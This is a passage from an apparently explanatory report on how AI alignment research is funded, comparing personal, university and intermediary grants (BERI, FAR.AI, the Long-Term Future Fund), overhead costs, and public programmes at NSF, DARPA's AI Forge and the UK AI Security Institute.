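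## Who receives the grant: the researcher, the university or a nonprofit between them

When a professor wins a grant, the university normally receives the money. A funder can instead pay the researcher personally, or pay a nonprofit that spends the money for researchers or regrants it to them. The choice determines who employs and insures the people on a project, who pays the taxes, who owns the computers and how much of the grant goes to fees. Avoiding the university can save a researcher a lot of time, but someone else then has to do the work it would have done.

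### Three routes for $100,000

Suppose a funder offers $100,000 for a year of research on deceptive behaviour in language models, including $20,000 for computing and travel.

A university that accepts a $100,000 grant as a sponsored award with 10 percent overhead keeps $9,091 and leaves $90,909 for the project. After $20,000 for computing and travel, $70,909 remains for staff. A postdoc with an $80,000 salary costs $101,920 a year at Stanford's benefits rate, so the remaining money covers a little over eight months. The university employs the postdoc, withholds tax from each payment and contributes to health insurance. Its liability insurance covers the work, and it normally owns any equipment the project buys.

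If the funder pays the researcher directly, nobody deducts overhead, and the researcher can live on the other $80,000 for the whole year. But the researcher has no employer to share social insurance taxes. In the United States, if the grant counts as self-employment income, the researcher owes both the worker's and the employer's share, about $11,300. An employee on the same salary would pay about $6,100. The researcher also owes income tax, and has to cover health insurance and pension savings from what remains. Students working towards a degree may do better, because US law generally doesn't tax scholarship money that they spend on tuition.

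An intermediary can hire the researcher as an employee or a contractor, and it can buy a computer and lend it to the lab. An intermediary that keeps 10 percent of everything it receives would take $10,000 of a $100,000 grant, slightly more than the university's $9,091. If other donors pay its running costs, it may take nothing.

| | Paid to the researcher | Paid to the university | Spent by an intermediary |
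|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | None | The university | The intermediary, unless it uses contractors |
| Insurance | The researcher buys it | The university provides it | The intermediary covers its employees, while contractors usually cover themselves |
| Tax on pay | The researcher files and pays | The university withholds it | The intermediary withholds it for employees, but contractors pay their own |
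| Owner of equipment | Usually the researcher | Usually the university | Usually the intermediary |
| Fee or overhead | None | $9,091 at the 10 percent limit | Nothing, or $10,000 at a 10 percent fee |
| Left for pay and project costs | $100,000 | $90,909 | $90,000 to $100,000 |

### Whom the Long-Term Future Fund paid

Two early rounds of the Long-Term Future Fund give a fairly detailed picture of who received personal grants. The Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020) describes ten grants from a regular round and one made separately, worth up to about $505,000 in total. In spring 2021, the Long-Term Future Fund made 27 grants worth $1,650,795. In both rounds, roughly half the money went to people or groups with a clear place in a university:

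| Recipient | November 2020 | Spring 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| PhD students | 4 grants, $254,798 | 5 grants, $381,869 |
| Faculty, for academic work | None | 2 grants, $271,500 |
| University centres, or assistants to their researchers | 2 grants, $8,034 | 3 grants, $114,917 |
| Share of the round's money | 52 percent | 47 percent |

Three of the ten university grants in 2021 and one of the six in 2020 concerned pandemics rather than AI safety.

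The largest student grants paid for PhDs that the usual sources would not fund in time. Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind engineer, applied to Cambridge after the standard funding deadline. The fund offered him up to $150,000 for three years of tuition and living expenses so that he could start without waiting a year. Amon Elders received $250,000 for a PhD in computer science, partly because little British funding was open to foreign students after Brexit. Another student got an Oxford offer too late to find money for his first seven months, and an $18,000 grant let him avoid a loan or a delay.

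Other students already had a university place but needed more income or more time. One PhD student in AI safety earned too little to replace a laptop, and the fund offered up to $40,000. Joel Becker, an economics student at New York University, received $42,000 to replace three years of teaching pay so he could do research instead. An Oxford student with a stipend of about $21,000 a year planned to spend a grant on home office equipment, a cleaner and quicker meals.

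A university research account would rarely pay for a cleaner, so the fund had to judge whether such spending was worthwhile. Adam Gleave, one of its managers, estimated that an extra $20,000 a year could buy a researcher two to eight more productive hours a week, or $50 to $200 per extra hour. He was very willing to pay $50 for an hour of a typical junior safety researcher's time, but leaned against paying $200. The estimate is a guess about how people use money, but it explains why a funder might supplement a student's stipend.

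Gleave was more hesitant about paying for whole PhDs. Good applicants can usually get money from a university, a government fellowship or a supervisor's grant, so a small fund's applicants will disproportionately be people whom others turned down. He thought most of the fund's PhD grants had probably brought forward degrees that students would have started anyway. This worry applies less to people like Elders, who had offers from Oxford and Cambridge but was ineligible for most other funding.

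Direct grants also suit people between jobs. Adam Shimi had finished a PhD in distributed computing and was having trouble finding a post during the pandemic, and a $60,000 grant let him work on AI alignment for a year while he looked. Lee Sharkey received $44,668 for research in the year before his PhD. Vanessa Kosoy, an independent researcher, received $100,000 in November 2020 to develop a mathematical theory of alignment.

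The fund's managers saw drawbacks to working alone. Gleave set a high bar for long periods of independent research because he thought few people are productive in isolation. Shimi had a stronger case because an experienced researcher spent about an hour a week advising him. Daniel Eth, another manager, worried about the lack of regular feedback when the fund supported one independent researcher for a third time. A student with a personal grant still has a supervisor and colleagues, so such grants probably work better inside a university than outside one.

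### The fund's recent practice

By spring 2023 the fund was spending about $1 million a month, roughly twice the total of its November 2020 round. It often offered new grantees about 70 percent of what similar work would pay in industry, and it provided no health insurance or office space.

The Long-Term Future Fund returned to grant rounds after a period of taking applications continuously, according to Linch, calebp and Habryka (2024) in *Announcing the Q1 2025 Long-Term Future Fund grant round*. Individuals and organisations anywhere in the world could apply until 15 February 2025, with decisions due by 31 March and payment expected in April. The decision date was about two weeks before the deadline for accepting American PhD offers. The fund expected most of the projects it supported to concern existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its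 future. Applicants with urgent requests could get a faster decision but had to meet a higher standard.

For part of that winter, the application form also barred any grant that ended after 31 August 2025, so a researcher paid in April would have had about four months before the grant had to end. In February, calebp, one of the fund's managers, told applicants that the fund had lifted the restriction and that active projects would not have to return money in August.

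### Why a personal grant rarely helps a professor

A professor already has a salary and usually needs money for students, staff and computers. A professor who personally received $100,000 would have to transfer it to the university, as a gift or a sponsored award, before it could fund a PhD student on the university's payroll. The university would deduct any fee it charges on such money, and the professor might also owe income tax on it.

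Universities and research laboratories also control what their staff do for outside funders. At Berkeley Lab, which the University of California runs for the US Department of Energy, *Strategic Partnership Projects (SPP)* (2023) requires the laboratory's contracts officers to process every outside proposal and award for sponsored research. Many universities also limit how much time professors may spend on paid outside work, or require permission for it. Some funders leave researchers no choice about who receives the grant. The UK's Alignment Project, for example, requires a lead applicant to hold an employment contract.

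The Long-Term Future Fund supported two faculty members in spring 2021. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, received $71,500 to improve a free online course on the economics of advanced AI. The grant paid for his time, a student assistant and video editing, which is closer to an outside project than to running a lab. The grant for David Krueger's Cambridge lab would ordinarily have had to go through the university. The fund lists both grants under the professor's name, so its public records don't show who legally received the money.

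Krueger's grant was also unrestricted, which let him make quick offers to students who were being pressed for an answer by other universities. A funder can therefore give a professor much of the freedom of a personal grant by making a gift to the university. But a gift doesn't help if the university is slow to hire an engineer or can't pay a particular supplier.

### The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative

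The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) deals with those problems by hiring people and buying things for university labs. Andrew Critch founded the charity in 2017, and Sawyer Bernath has run it since 2020, according to EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. Despite its name, it is independent of UC Berkeley. By July 2022 it had received about $17 million, including more than $7 million from Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer, and more than $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy.

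BERI's first large client was Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley. Open Philanthropy recommended $403,890 for this work in July 2017, a year after it had funded the centre itself. It explained in *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration* (2017) that it did so because academic institutions often find it hard to spend money flexibly on technical, administrative and other support. BERI had already helped the centre with web development and events. The grant would let BERI hire contractors and part-time staff, possibly including research engineers and illustrators, and would help pay its core staff.

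The problem was how a university spends money after receiving it, so a larger grant to the centre would not have solved it. If a lab wants an engineer for a month, the job is too short for an ordinary university appointment but still requires a contract, payroll and approvals.

*Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty?* (sawyer, 2022) gives examples of the service, including hiring a research assistant for a month at two days' notice, paying contractors abroad and buying from a supplier that the university doesn't support. BERI also pays for monthly software subscriptions, graphic designers and copy editors. In a 2023 call for applicants, BERI also listed research equipment, food for events and an Uber account for travel.

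Some of the help is closer to research. In spring 2021, the Long-Term Future Fund granted $48,000 for two research engineers, Cody Wild and Steven Wang, to work with Russell's centre through BERI. Evan Hubinger, who evaluated the grant, thought it would be a waste for the centre's alignment researchers to spend much of their time on routine engineering. The engineers worked mostly on their own, so a weak hire would have done less damage than on a team with a shared codebase. Both had already worked with the centre, and Gleave, who knew their work, had found them helpful.

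In April 2026, BERI advertised for a part-time executive research assistant at the Princeton Safe Robotics Laboratory. It also employs specialists for longer projects. In 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended a $713,000 grant to BERI for work on AI standards and frameworks for managing AI risks, according to *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — AI Risk Management Frameworks (2024)*. Open Philanthropy made a separate grant to UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity for related work.

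### How labs get BERI's help

University research groups and individual academics can apply when BERI opens a call for applications. The 2023 deadline was 31 August. BERI looks for research that fits its mission and doesn't charge the groups it selects for its help. Open Philanthropy later recommended a $70,000 grant so that BERI could take more groups into its 2024 cohort.

A funder can also give BERI money to support a named lab. Open Philanthropy recommended $59,400 for Anca Dragan's InterACT Laboratory at UC Berkeley and $30,000 over three years for Dylan Hadfield-Menell's Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT. At $10,000 a year, the MIT grant could cover software, travel and an occasional contractor, but it was far less than the cost of a PhD student.

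Sometimes a funder splits a grant between the university and BERI. In May 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended $380,800 for the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, which runs a summer research fellowship. The university's share was $244,728, according to Good Ventures' *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2025)* (2025), so BERI's was $136,072, or about 36 percent. Splitting the grant lets each organisation pay for what it handles best, and the university is openly a party to the project.

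The best evidence that labs benefit is a survey BERI ran in January 2022. BERI wrote to 58 people across its 14 university collaborations and received 28 replies. On average, respondents said that 35 percent of the projects BERI helped would probably not have happened otherwise. They said another 54 percent would have happened more slowly or with more effort, and that BERI had made 1 percent slower or harder.

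These figures are probably too favorable to BERI. It mostly surveyed people it had helped recently, about half of them didn't reply, and everyone had received the help free. The calculation also gives each respondent equal weight, whether BERI had helped with one project or twenty. Still, the main finding is plausible, because BERI usually speeds up work and less often makes it possible. A lab with a fast, flexible university office would gain less.

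### BERI's size

By 2026, BERI had supported more than 150 groups and projects and spent more than $33 million on its programmes since 2017. Early in 2024, it was working with 37 university groups, up from 14 at the time of the survey two years earlier, and its full-time core staff had just grown from one person to two (BERI, 2024).

BERI's tax return for 2023 lists 30 employees and $6.95 million of spending, according to Civic Intelligence's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. More than half of the money, $3.72 million, went to MATS, a training programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. The six best-paid employees were two machine learning engineers, a policy analyst, the two directors of MATS and BERI's executive director, who earned the least of the six.

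BERI's spending rose to $7.57 million in 2024, but that figure is a poor measure of its current work with universities. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists BERI as a donor of $450,000 in March 2025, which suggests that MATS was handling its own money by then. Excluding MATS, BERI spent about $3.2 million in 2023, including $389,745 of grant money that it returned to funders.

### Regranting and fiscal sponsorship

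FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does its own AI safety research, is a different kind of intermediary. It chooses researchers and funds them from a $12 million Open Philanthropy grant, according to FAR.AI's *Grantmaking*. Because it had little capacity to evaluate proposals, FAR.AI initially considered only people nominated by experts with a strong track record, though it planned public calls.

Its grants include four to named academics:

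- Nicholas Tomlin, at UC Berkeley, studies how to explain the decisions of AI systems that outperform people, using games such as chess and Go.
- Wenbo Guo, at UC Santa Barbara, is building automated tests for weaknesses in language models.
- Ashwinee Panda, at the University of Maryland, works on making safety training harder to undo or get round.
- Florian Tramèr, at ETH Zurich, studies several ways in which AI systems fail under attack, including poisoned training data.

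Regranting lets a large funder use the judgement of people who know the research well. A regrant that goes to a university is subject to the same rules as any other grant, so regranting doesn't by itself solve a professor's problems with hiring and purchasing. Regranting can also add a second charge. If a regranter kept 5 percent of $100,000 and the university then took overhead of 10 percent of direct costs, the professor would have $86,364 to spend. Nomination also favours people the nominators already know, so a new professor outside those circles may never get the chance to apply.

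A fiscal sponsor is an established nonprofit that receives money for a project that isn't a legal organisation of its own. In the most complete form of sponsorship, the project becomes part of the sponsor, which employs its staff and owns its assets. The Apereo Foundation, which supports open-source software for education and research, offers this form along with payroll, insurance, legal services and tax reporting, according to Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *Apereo Foundation*. A lab whose testing software is used at many universities might prefer this arrangement to an account at one of them. Educopia's *Fiscal Sponsorship* describes a similar service for knowledge organisations, with regular meetings where projects learn from one another.

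Sponsors usually charge a percentage of a project's income or spending, often between 5 and 15 percent, so a sponsor can cost more than a university that accepts 10 percent overhead. Projects choose a sponsor mainly because hiring and purchasing are faster, or because the project can move with its leader from one university to another.

BERI now offers fiscal sponsorship as well as help for university groups. Its accounts give a rough idea of what an intermediary costs to run. Excluding the returned grants, BERI spent about $353,000 on management in 2023, or 5.7 percent of its $6.2 million of programme spending. The true figure is probably higher, because BERI provides administration to labs and its accounts may count much of that as programme spending.

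### Staff the university doesn't employ

An engineer employed by BERI may work beside a PhD student on the same experiment but has no employment contract with the university, so the lab may have to arrange building access, a computer account and permission to handle research data. The professor and BERI need to agree in advance who owns any important code the engineer writes. The professor directs the engineer's day-to-day work, while BERI is responsible for pay and discipline, so a dispute would involve both.

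This matters little for a web designer or copy editor, who needs only a contract and some files, but much more for a research engineer who stays for a year. A visiting appointment at the university can solve most of the practical problems, but arranging one takes some of the time the lab hoped to save by going to BERI.

University policy is a more serious difficulty. If a university requires every outside research award to go through its own offices, paying BERI to hire a lab's engineer can look like a way round the rule. In BERI's defence, the lab receives a service, not money, so there may be no award for the university to accept. That defence is reasonable when BERI buys a poster or a plane ticket, but weaker when it pays for most of a project's staff, because the professor is then running outside-funded research that the university hasn't reviewed. US federal agencies also require researchers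 to disclose many kinds of outside support, which can include free staff or equipment.

At the end of 2023, BERI owned equipment worth $558,739 after depreciation. If a professor moves to another university, a server that BERI lends to the lab can move with the project. But a university that houses the server still powers, cools and secures a machine it doesn't own.

### Depending on a second organisation

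A lab that relies on BERI needs both BERI and the university to keep functioning. BERI's core staff is very small. In 2026 it advertised for a deputy director to do work that would be split into five or six roles at a larger organisation. It wanted someone who could eventually take over from the director. Looking for a successor early is sensible, but it also shows how much BERI depends on one or two people.

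Donors can also cause problems for nonprofits. BERI received $100,000 from the FTX Future Fund before FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a later EA Forum post was titled "BERI Returns All FTX Funds". In 2024, BERI spent $1.8 million more than it took in, leaving it with $4.3 million. That would last about seven months at its 2024 rate of spending, though its costs have probably fallen since MATS began handling its own money.

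Researchers can also lose BERI's help when they change jobs. One respondent to BERI's survey said they had left their organisation, no longer qualified and had to move their operations elsewhere. University employees face the same problem, so BERI is no worse than a university in this respect, but a personal grant gives researchers more independence.

One argument for involving a nonprofit as well as a university is that depending on two organisations can be safer than depending on one. Ozzie Gooen, a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, argued in 2021 that the most prestigious universities sometimes have the most restrictive funding policies, and that the nonprofit BERI offered an alternative for things they tend not to fund. He had used BERI to pay contractors on a forecasting project and was confident he couldn't have done so otherwise. He also guessed that giving a dollar to BERI for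 its work with a group was worth somewhat more than giving the group another dollar. His experience was with paying contractors, which is probably where BERI has the greatest advantage over a university.

### Whether an intermediary avoids overhead

BERI doesn't charge the labs it helps, but it still has to pay for staff, insurance and accounting. Open Philanthropy's first grant included money for BERI's core staff. In 2021, the Long-Term Future Fund granted $60,000 through BERI for the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, and part of it was for BERI's own operations. Donors therefore still pay overhead, though perhaps less than they would through a university.

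Suppose a lab needs an engineer who costs $150,000 a year with benefits:

| Who employs the engineer | Payment for shared costs | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| University, at Stanford's 54 percent rate | $81,000 | The university |
| University, at the 10 percent limit | $15,000 | The university |
| BERI, at its 2023 management cost of 5.7 percent | About $8,500 | BERI |

If the engineer works from home on rented computers, most of the saving is real. The university provides no desk, payroll or purchasing, and BERI has no campus to maintain because its own team works remotely. The professor still supervises the engineer, but would do so under any arrangement.

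If the engineer works in the lab, the university provides the desk, network and electricity without reimbursement. It receives $15,000 less in overhead than it would from a grant at the 10 percent limit, but it no longer has to employ the engineer or handle the purchasing. The university may save on administration, but it now has to pay the building costs from its general funds.

Applicants to Coefficient Giving have a further reason to use an intermediary, because the 10 percent limit doesn't apply to intermediaries. To employ the same engineer, a nonprofit could ask for 15 percent, or $22,500, while a university could ask for only $15,000. The intermediary can be worth the extra $7,500 if it hires in two days someone the university would take two months to appoint. If both would take equally long, the funder would pay more for the same engineer.

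## Government grants for AI alignment

With a government grant, a professor can avoid many of the arrangements that philanthropic money requires. NSF pays a university's negotiated overhead rate, so the professor needs no waiver or recovery plan. On the earlier $500,000 project, NSF would pay $236,000 of overhead, compared with $50,000 from Coefficient Giving. University accounts already follow federal rules, so a federal award needs little special handling.

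Public grants also count in academic careers. Three to ten outside experts usually review an NSF proposal, and a tenure committee that knows nothing about AI alignment can still see that the professor won a national competition. The committee would probably value a grant less if it came from a small fund whose own managers chose the project.

Most public money for AI research has little to do with alignment. Governments often fund "trustworthy AI", a broad field that includes fairness, privacy and the reliability of systems such as driverless cars. Alignment is the narrower problem of making AI systems act according to people's goals, without unintended or harmful behaviour. NSF invests over $700 million a year in AI, according to its page *Super Intelligence*. Only a small part of that has gone to programmes on AI safety, and less still to alignment.

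### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

In February 2023, NSF opened an AI safety programme with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants. The call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), offered $20 million over two financial years, with about nine awards expected in each. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme.

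Universities could apply for two kinds of award. A Foundation project could receive up to $800,000 over at most three years. A Synergy project could receive between $800,001 and $1.5 million over at most four years, but had to include experiments on a working system. A four-year award would cover most of an American PhD, and few of the philanthropic project grants last nearly that long.

NSF set no limit on overhead. It also barred applicants from volunteering to pay part of a project's costs, so a wealthy university couldn't improve its chances by offering its own money. The award sizes included overhead, though, so less than the full amount was left for research. At Stanford's 54 percent rate, an $800,000 award whose costs all fall within the federal base pays for about $519,000 of research, roughly enough for one postdoc and one PhD student for three years. With overhead at 10 percent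 of direct costs, the same award would pay for about $727,000 of research.

Open Philanthropy's money paid for much more overhead than its own policy would have allowed on a direct grant. If NSF spread Open Philanthropy's $5 million evenly across its awards and universities charged a 54 percent overhead rate, about $1.75 million went to overhead. Open Philanthropy's 10 percent limit would have allowed about $455,000.

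The arrangement could still have been worthwhile for Open Philanthropy because NSF planned to add $15 million. At a 54 percent overhead rate, sending $5 million through NSF funded about $1.3 million less research than granting it directly at 10 percent. NSF's $15 million would fund about $9.7 million of research. If at least 13 percent of that would otherwise have gone to subjects other than safety, the partnership produced more safety research in total than direct grants would have.

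This calculation assigns every safety project the same value, and NSF, not Open Philanthropy, ran the review and chose the projects. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe, read unattributed reviews and receive the annual reports on funded projects, but their employees could not take part in any proposal.

### What the programme funded

On October 31, 2023, NSF (2023) announced the first awards, which gave eleven projects a total of $10.9 million, an average of about $991,000 each. Applications had been due on May 26, so applicants waited about five months, a little less than the six months within which NSF aims to respond.

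Only two of the eleven projects in NSF's announcement deal directly with generative AI. A Harvard project sought mathematical assurances that systems such as ChatGPT would behave as intended. Researchers at UCLA and the University of Illinois planned to assess the safety of AI systems that generate sequences, such as text, and to enforce limits on what they produce.

Most of the other projects concerned machines that act in the physical world or the methods for training them. A Princeton project would monitor robots and intervene when necessary, researchers at Virginia Tech and Berkeley would study power systems, and a University of Virginia project would test self-driving software in rare but realistic situations. A University of Wisconsin project on recognising unfamiliar data could apply to many kinds of AI.

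If each received the average award, the two generative AI projects got about $2 million in total, less than 0.3 percent of what NSF now invests in AI each year. This count is narrow, since a method for supervising a robot might later help with a language model, but the full $10.9 million clearly overstates alignment funding.

The wording of the call covered some alignment research. It invited work on reverse-engineering the internal logic of models, and one of its examples of a silent failure was a system that competently achieves an unintended objective. But NSF excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, which would have ruled out much of the work on how people trick language models into giving dangerous answers. It also required every proposal to validate its methods on an actual system with a stated safety guarantee, or on a simulation of one. Researchers in robotics and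 control engineering have long worked with such guarantees, but alignment researchers often can't yet define the property they want to guarantee.

Proposals for the second round were due on January 16, 2024. NSF set no later deadline and has since archived the programme. Alignment researchers can still apply to NSF's general programmes, and in 2026 NSF released 12 funding notices worth over $1.5 billion for foundational research. Their proposals compete with those on many other subjects, and the reviewers may not know alignment.

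### AI Forge

The US programme closest to alignment in late 2026 is AI Forge. NSF runs it jointly with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military. The White House called for such a programme in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, according to DARPA's *AI Forge Report* (2026). In January 2026, eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies met to help choose the research problems.

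They settled on 15 problems in three areas, which NSF says the programme will revisit every six months:

- **Interpretability** aims to make the behaviour and decisions of AI systems understandable to people.
- **AI control** develops tools that show whether a model stays within set limits, and prepares for human control of more capable systems.
- **Adversarial robustness** studies how AI systems can keep working properly under deliberate attack.

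The first two areas overlap heavily with alignment research. Attacks on models, which the 2023 programme excluded, are now a main subject. But the purpose is national security, so a project that matters mainly for civilian AI may be a poor fit.

DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a special notice to universities, described projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, lasting up to a year. In the first cycle, each award was limited to $1.5 million over 12 months, according to *About AI Forge*, the website of GovSignals, which operates the programme's platform. The limit includes overhead but not computing costs, which applicants estimate separately.

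If a university charges 54 percent overhead on all direct costs, the $1.5 million award covers about $974,000 of direct costs. That would pay nine postdocs for a year, but few labs could find that many willing to move for a one-year job. The award is larger than most philanthropic grants and pays overhead, but it would fund only one year of a five-year PhD.

Public money can also pass through an intermediary. The nonprofit Riverside Research administers AI Forge and pays the chosen universities through subcontracts. DARPA asked whether each university had ever signed such a subcontract within 30 days of selection, and told those unwilling to share intellectual property not to respond. How quickly universities get the money therefore depends on the same contracts offices that slow down private grants.

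Each university may submit one abstract per cycle, so a professor may have to win an internal contest before applying. If a university submits several, the programme evaluates only the first that meets the rules. NSF's 2023 programme had no such limit. An abstract also needs a letter of endorsement from the university. Shortlisted teams then present their plans at a Pitch Day, normally at their own expense.

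The principal investigator must spend at least 20 percent of their time on the project and must be a US citizen or permanent resident. A professor on an H-1B visa, the usual temporary visa for skilled workers, may be the technical lead but not a principal or co-principal investigator. Every foreign participant, including permanent residents, must file extra documents and get approval before the pitch phase. These rules could be a serious obstacle for AI labs, which often have many foreign students and postdocs.

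Demand is nevertheless high, with nearly 130 responses to the request for information, according to DARPA's *AI Forge*. The first deadline for proposals was August 24, 2026, according to Granted AI's *AI Forge*. GovSignals lists 129 participating institutions but no open challenges or active projects. New calls should come about every six months, so the next would be around February 2027.

The first deadline for AI Forge came more than two and a half years after the last deadline for NSF's safety programme. A professor who started a lab in early 2024 and relied on these two programmes would have spent much of the time before tenure waiting to apply.

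### NSF's budget

NSF's general budget limits how far it can fill such gaps. The funding bill for the 2026 fiscal year gave the agency $8.75 billion, a cut of 3.4 percent, but kept its research account flat, AIP reported. For 2027, the president requested only about $4 billion, while a House subcommittee proposed $7 billion, according to FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026). The full House Appropriations Committee advanced the subcommittee's proposal on May 13 by 32 votes to 28, according to AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026).

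Even the House figure would cut NSF's budget by 20 percent, or $1.75 billion. That is two and a half times what NSF invests in AI each year, though NSF could protect AI by cutting other fields more.

Congress has not settled the 2027 budget. It passed a temporary measure that continues 2026 funding levels until December 11, 2026, according to Harvard's *Congress Extends Government Funding Through December 11* (2026). The measure also continues the ban on unilateral changes to federal overhead rates. For now, an NSF grant is worth more to a university than a philanthropic grant for the same research, but professors can't be sure how many NSF grants there will be.

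### Britain's first two schemes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has run three grant programmes, and only the Alignment Project is mainly about alignment. The first programme, the Systemic Safety Grants, funded research on how society could withstand the effects of AI in areas such as health, education and critical infrastructure. AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* contrasts this research with work on making the models themselves safer.

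Each Systemic Safety project could receive up to £200,000. The institute selected 20 projects, so the grants would total at most £4 million if every grant stayed within that limit. UK Research and Innovation handled the applications through two of its councils, but the institute made the final choice.

Project leads had to work for an eligible organisation in Britain, and foreign partners could receive no more than 30 percent of a grant, or £60,000 for the largest grants. The programme normally paid 80 percent of subcontractors' full economic costs, so it would pay £32,000 of a £40,000 subcontract and the other £8,000 would have to come from another source. A professor who moved from philanthropic to public funding would still have had to explain a shortfall to the university.

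The UK AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offers £50,000 to £200,000 for research on AI safety and security, including cyber-attacks, misuse and ways around a model's safeguards. Researchers at universities and nonprofits anywhere in the world can apply. The institute aims to respond to an initial application within two to four weeks, allows about two weeks to develop a full proposal and decides within four weeks after that. An applicant could therefore have an answer in ten weeks or less, compared with the six months NSF aims for.

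At first, the fund paid grantees only when they completed their projects. After three months and more than a hundred applications, AISI responded to feedback from potential applicants by switching to monthly payments in arrears, made after the grantee has spent the money. AISI said this would ease cash-flow problems, especially for smaller organisations.

Suppose a nonprofit wins £180,000 for a six-month project and spends it evenly. Under the original rule, it would have had to cover the whole £180,000 from its own funds before being reimbursed. With monthly payments, it covers £30,000 at a time, or £60,000 if each payment takes another month to arrive. A large university can manage either, but a small nonprofit might have run out of money under the original rule. Philanthropic funders' payment schedules can be easier to manage. Schmidt Sciences, for example, pays for large projects one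 year at a time.

### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is by far the largest of the three British programmes. It opened on 30 July 2025 with £15 million and offered £50,000 to £1 million per project, with larger grants possible. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of roughly £450,000.

Much of the growth may have come from private sources. The UK AI Security Institute named nine funders when the programme opened, including Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences, and now names sixteen. Five of the seven additions are private funders, including OpenAI and Microsoft. The other two are the Australian government and CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. The list does not give each funder's contribution, so the whole £27 million cannot be counted as government spending.

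The programme pays all eligible costs, whereas UK Research and Innovation normally pays 80 percent of full economic cost. But eligible costs may not include all the overhead that a university calculates. AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* gives applicants three options: claim no overhead, claim 20 percent of labour costs, or calculate the overhead and submit the figures for review. AISI says it can process an application much faster if the university chooses the 20 percent option, because that option requires no further documents.

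The earlier British project has a full economic cost of £500,000, including £300,000 for new staff, computing and travel. If £220,000 of that is for staff, the professor's time, at £50,000, brings labour to £270,000, and the 20 percent option pays £54,000 of overhead. Buildings and central services cost £150,000, so the university is £96,000 short.

| Terms for the £500,000 project | Funder pays | University must find |
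|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, no overhead | £350,000 | £150,000 |
| Alignment Project, 20 percent of labour | £404,000 | £96,000 |
| Alignment Project, calculated overhead accepted in full | £500,000 | Nothing |
| UK Research and Innovation, 80 percent of the total | £400,000 | £100,000 |
| Schmidt Sciences, 10 percent of the award | £389,000 | £111,000 |
| Overhead at 10 percent of direct costs | £385,000 | £115,000 |

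The 20 percent option is therefore worth only £19,000 more to this university than a philanthropic funder's 10 percent of direct costs. The university would receive the same overhead under either rule if labour made up half of direct costs. If the project spent £100,000 on labour and £250,000 on computing and travel, the university would receive £20,000 of overhead under the 20 percent option and £35,000 under the philanthropic rule.

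The calculated option could remove the shortfall, but the institute accepts only overhead that directly supports the project, such as office rent, administration and shared computer systems. It may refuse a university's claim for part of its library costs. The professor also has to weigh a larger payment against a slower process, when projects are meant to start soon after the award.

The overhead gap is bigger for American universities. If $300,000 of the earlier $500,000 project is labour, the 20 percent option pays $60,000 of overhead, while Stanford's negotiated rate would pay $216,000. For an American university, the Alignment Project's simplest terms are closer to Coefficient Giving's than to NSF's.

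### Equipment, cash and exchange rates

The cost rules favour renting computers over buying them. The programme excludes capital spending for long-term use, and grantees must deduct what equipment will be worth at the end of the project. If a lab buys a £40,000 server that it could resell for £25,000 when the project ends, it can claim only £15,000. The programme also offers cloud computing credits, which could be more useful to many labs than a server.

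Foreign universities must convert their budgets into pounds at the exchange rate on the day they apply, and the programme pays them in pounds. If the pound then falls by 5 percent against the dollar, an American university that budgeted $500,000 receives $475,000. It can't add a reserve to its budget to cover the loss, because the programme does not pay contingency costs.

Like the Challenge Fund, the Alignment Project normally pays monthly in arrears, after the grantee has reported on milestones. The UK AI Security Institute may make one payment in advance in exceptional circumstances. For a £450,000 project over 18 months, the university would have to cover about £25,000 a month until it is reimbursed, which is a small sum for a university. The professor has to keep reporting on time for the institute to pay. Grantees typically also have a monthly call with a research sponsor from the institute.

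When an applicant asked whether the money could come as an unrestricted gift, the institute answered that its grants carry conditions such as deliverables, monitoring and a payment schedule. It typically does not negotiate the funding agreement. The university owns any resulting intellectual property but gives the Alignment Project a free worldwide licence that the project can pass on to others. A university whose policies conflict with one of these terms may have to turn down the grant, whereas it could often ask a foundation to change the wording.

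### Who can lead a project, and what happens if they move

The lead applicant must have an employment contract with the host organisation for the whole length of the grant. This excludes most PhD students, because British universities generally don't employ them as staff. A student who had the idea for a project can still join as a collaborator. Postdocs can apply, but one with only a year left on their contract can't lead an 18-month project.

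Independent researchers can also apply, and the institute decides case by case whether to match them with an organisation that will administer the grant. A personal grant from the Long-Term Future Fund is simpler for them because it doesn't require a host organisation.

If the lead applicant moves to another university, the institute terminates the agreement, because its contract is with the original university. The applicant can't take the grant with them, and any postdoc or student who depends on it may lose their funding. NSF grants can often follow a professor if NSF and both universities agree. The Alignment Project's rule is closer to Harvard's rule for gifts, which also stay with the university when a professor leaves.

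The rule matters most to junior researchers, who change jobs more often than senior professors. A postdoc who wins a grant and then receives a faculty offer elsewhere might have to delay the move, turn down the offer or give up the project.

The institute was unlikely to repeat the programme in 2026, so a British professor who planned to reapply that year was in much the same position as an American professor waiting for NSF to reopen its safety programme.

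### Canada, Australia and the European Union

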